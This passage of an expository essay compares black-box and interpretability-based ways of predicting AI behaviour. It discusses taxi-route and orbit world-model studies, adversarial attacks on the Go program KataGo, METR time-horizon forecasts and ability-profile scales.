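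But confidence is a fairly weak baseline. A black-box tester could also ask each question in several ways and check whether the answers agree, but Huang and colleagues did not include this in their comparison. Their method also requires someone to have already worked out how the model does the task. For multiple-choice questions on many subjects, researchers know little more than that the model has to pick an option, and confidence did slightly better than their method on familiar questions of this kind. The mechanisms in these tasks were comparisons and look-ups, so the results don't show whether knowing that a model plans improves predictions.

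### Good routes from a bad map

A model can score highly despite having a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan based on real taxi journeys. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, and the transformers learned to predict the next turn. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random ones.

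Both networks gave legal directions almost every time. The first also found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows how often the whole journey was still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
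| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Checking the next turn was far too easy a test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns can hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

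A simple internal test also failed to reveal the problem, since a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes. Better behavioural tests revealed it. One checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same place and have the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50, the same order as in the detour test.

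Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the second network's directions. The map contained impossible streets, so they concluded that this network, too, was very far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found otherwise. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations, each with at least 90% accuracy. For 94% of the intersections they could test, overwriting the network's current position with that intersection usually made the network take the correct next turn from there.

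The network had a good map but sometimes failed to track its current position. This happened mainly on long journeys when the destination was still far away. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the network's current position, its success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard, so that network's map was poor.

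Behavioural tests had already shown which network was more reliable. The internal analysis also explained when the better one would fail and suggested more training on long journeys far from the destination as a remedy. But map quality did not determine performance. A smaller network with an equally good map succeeded on 77.5% of the detour journeys, apparently because it lost its place less often.

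### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a transformer they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new solar systems.

A physicist who understood those orbits could also work out the forces behind them. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

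F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network some correct forces as further training and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and they got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which neither the distance nor the second mass plays any part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

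This result doesn't conflict with the theorem that links general competence to a world model, because predicting positions is one narrow task. Later work suggests that the failure isn't inevitable for transformers. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) identifies three design features that help a network learn Newton's laws, and reports that the length of the past trajectory given to the network controls which model of motion it learns.

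The test by Vafa and colleagues changes the network's weights through further training, but uses only outputs to assess the result. They preferred this to examining activations because a network may contain information that it doesn't use on new tasks. The test also had some predictive value. Among networks trained on the board game Othello, those that did better on the test also did better when the researchers retrained them for new tasks, such as deciding which colour had more pieces.

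### A weakness that survives search

The taxi and orbit networks had no built-in planner, but programs that search can also fail in strange positions. KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines a network with search, as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained specifically to defeat it. The opponent lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group.

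The trick worked even when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search probably doesn't fix the problem because KataGo uses its network to choose which lines to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may not look closely at the moves that capture it.

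KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which made 4,096 visits per move. After more training of this kind, another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The original attack won more often against the undefended program, so the added training helped but did not remove the weakness. Humans can easily handle all of these ring-shaped positions.

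Knowing that KataGo uses planning would have led an assessor to make the wrong prediction here. A detailed account of how its network judges rings of stones might have revealed the weakness, but the researchers found it by training an opponent against KataGo, and examined the network's activations on those rings afterwards.

DeepMind's 2021 XLand agents failed in a simpler way. They learned by reinforcement learning in a great variety of simulated 3D worlds and could play many games they had never seen, but they fell into chasms, which had not appeared in their training worlds. An agent that planned with a model learned in those same worlds might have fallen in too, since its model would have had no examples of chasms. In this case, a list of what the training worlds contained would have helped a tester more than knowing whether the agents planned. That fits the black-box view's emphasis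 on the information that goes into a system.

### Forecasting without looking inside

METR's time horizons are the best-known forecasts that don't rely on knowing the mechanism. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

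Earlier versions of this trend can now be compared with what happened. METR once estimated a doubling time of seven months. Starting from a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, that gives

2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

after 20 months, in November 2026. The measured figure was nearly four times as high, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

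The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's estimates of human times were consistently off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

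Long tasks are also difficult to add. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure stronger models. The November update added longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

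Applying the trend to other kinds of work is therefore risky. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are Naam's own calculation, and they test an extrapolation rather than METR's direct measurements. They still suggest that the error can be far larger for other kinds of tasks than for the original kind.

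A time horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. A horizon of 27 hours means only that the model should complete about half of all similar 27-hour tasks.

Ability profiles are meant to predict how a system will perform in new situations. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes 18 scales for what a question demands, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale (*Scales++*, 2025). The tested system's results on many rated questions then give its ability level on each scale. If a system usually handles quantitative reasoning at level 3 but fails at level 4, an assessor would expect it to fail a new physics question that demands level 4 quantitative reasoning, even if it knows all the physics.

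The paper reports high predictive power for individual questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. The method does not use activations, and it should work best when the questions rated difficult on the scales are also difficult for the system. KataGo's weakness would be hard to find this way, because ring-shaped groups are easy for people and would probably get a low difficulty rating.

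### Comparing the predictions

Of these methods, only the time-horizon trend has forecast results that did not yet exist. The others predicted results that researchers had set aside or could generate immediately. Those tests are fair, but researchers can more easily make the new cases resemble the old ones. The trend also covers a much longer period, 20 months compared with five moves in Sokoban. But it predicts the average performance of future models, while the internal methods predict what one existing system will do in a particular case. A fourfold error in task length therefore can't be compared with 87% accuracy on five moves.

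A fair comparison would use several agents with equal scores, some of which plan and some of which don't. Two teams with the same time and computing power would predict what each agent would do in the same new situations. One team could only query the agents, while the other could also read their activations. None of these studies has made this comparison. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for methods that look inside models.

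A competition announced in July 2026, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. The organisers plan to give teams difficult mathematics problems that a language model has solved. Teams will predict whether the model will still be right after the organisers alter the problem, for example by changing the lengths of a triangle's sides. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on one model, a probe that read its activations was right 58% of the time, and a method based on its uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so it is unclear which method is better. Teams may combine behavioural and internal evidence, so a winning entry will not necessarily show how much the internal evidence contributed. Teams also do not have to determine whether the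 model plans.
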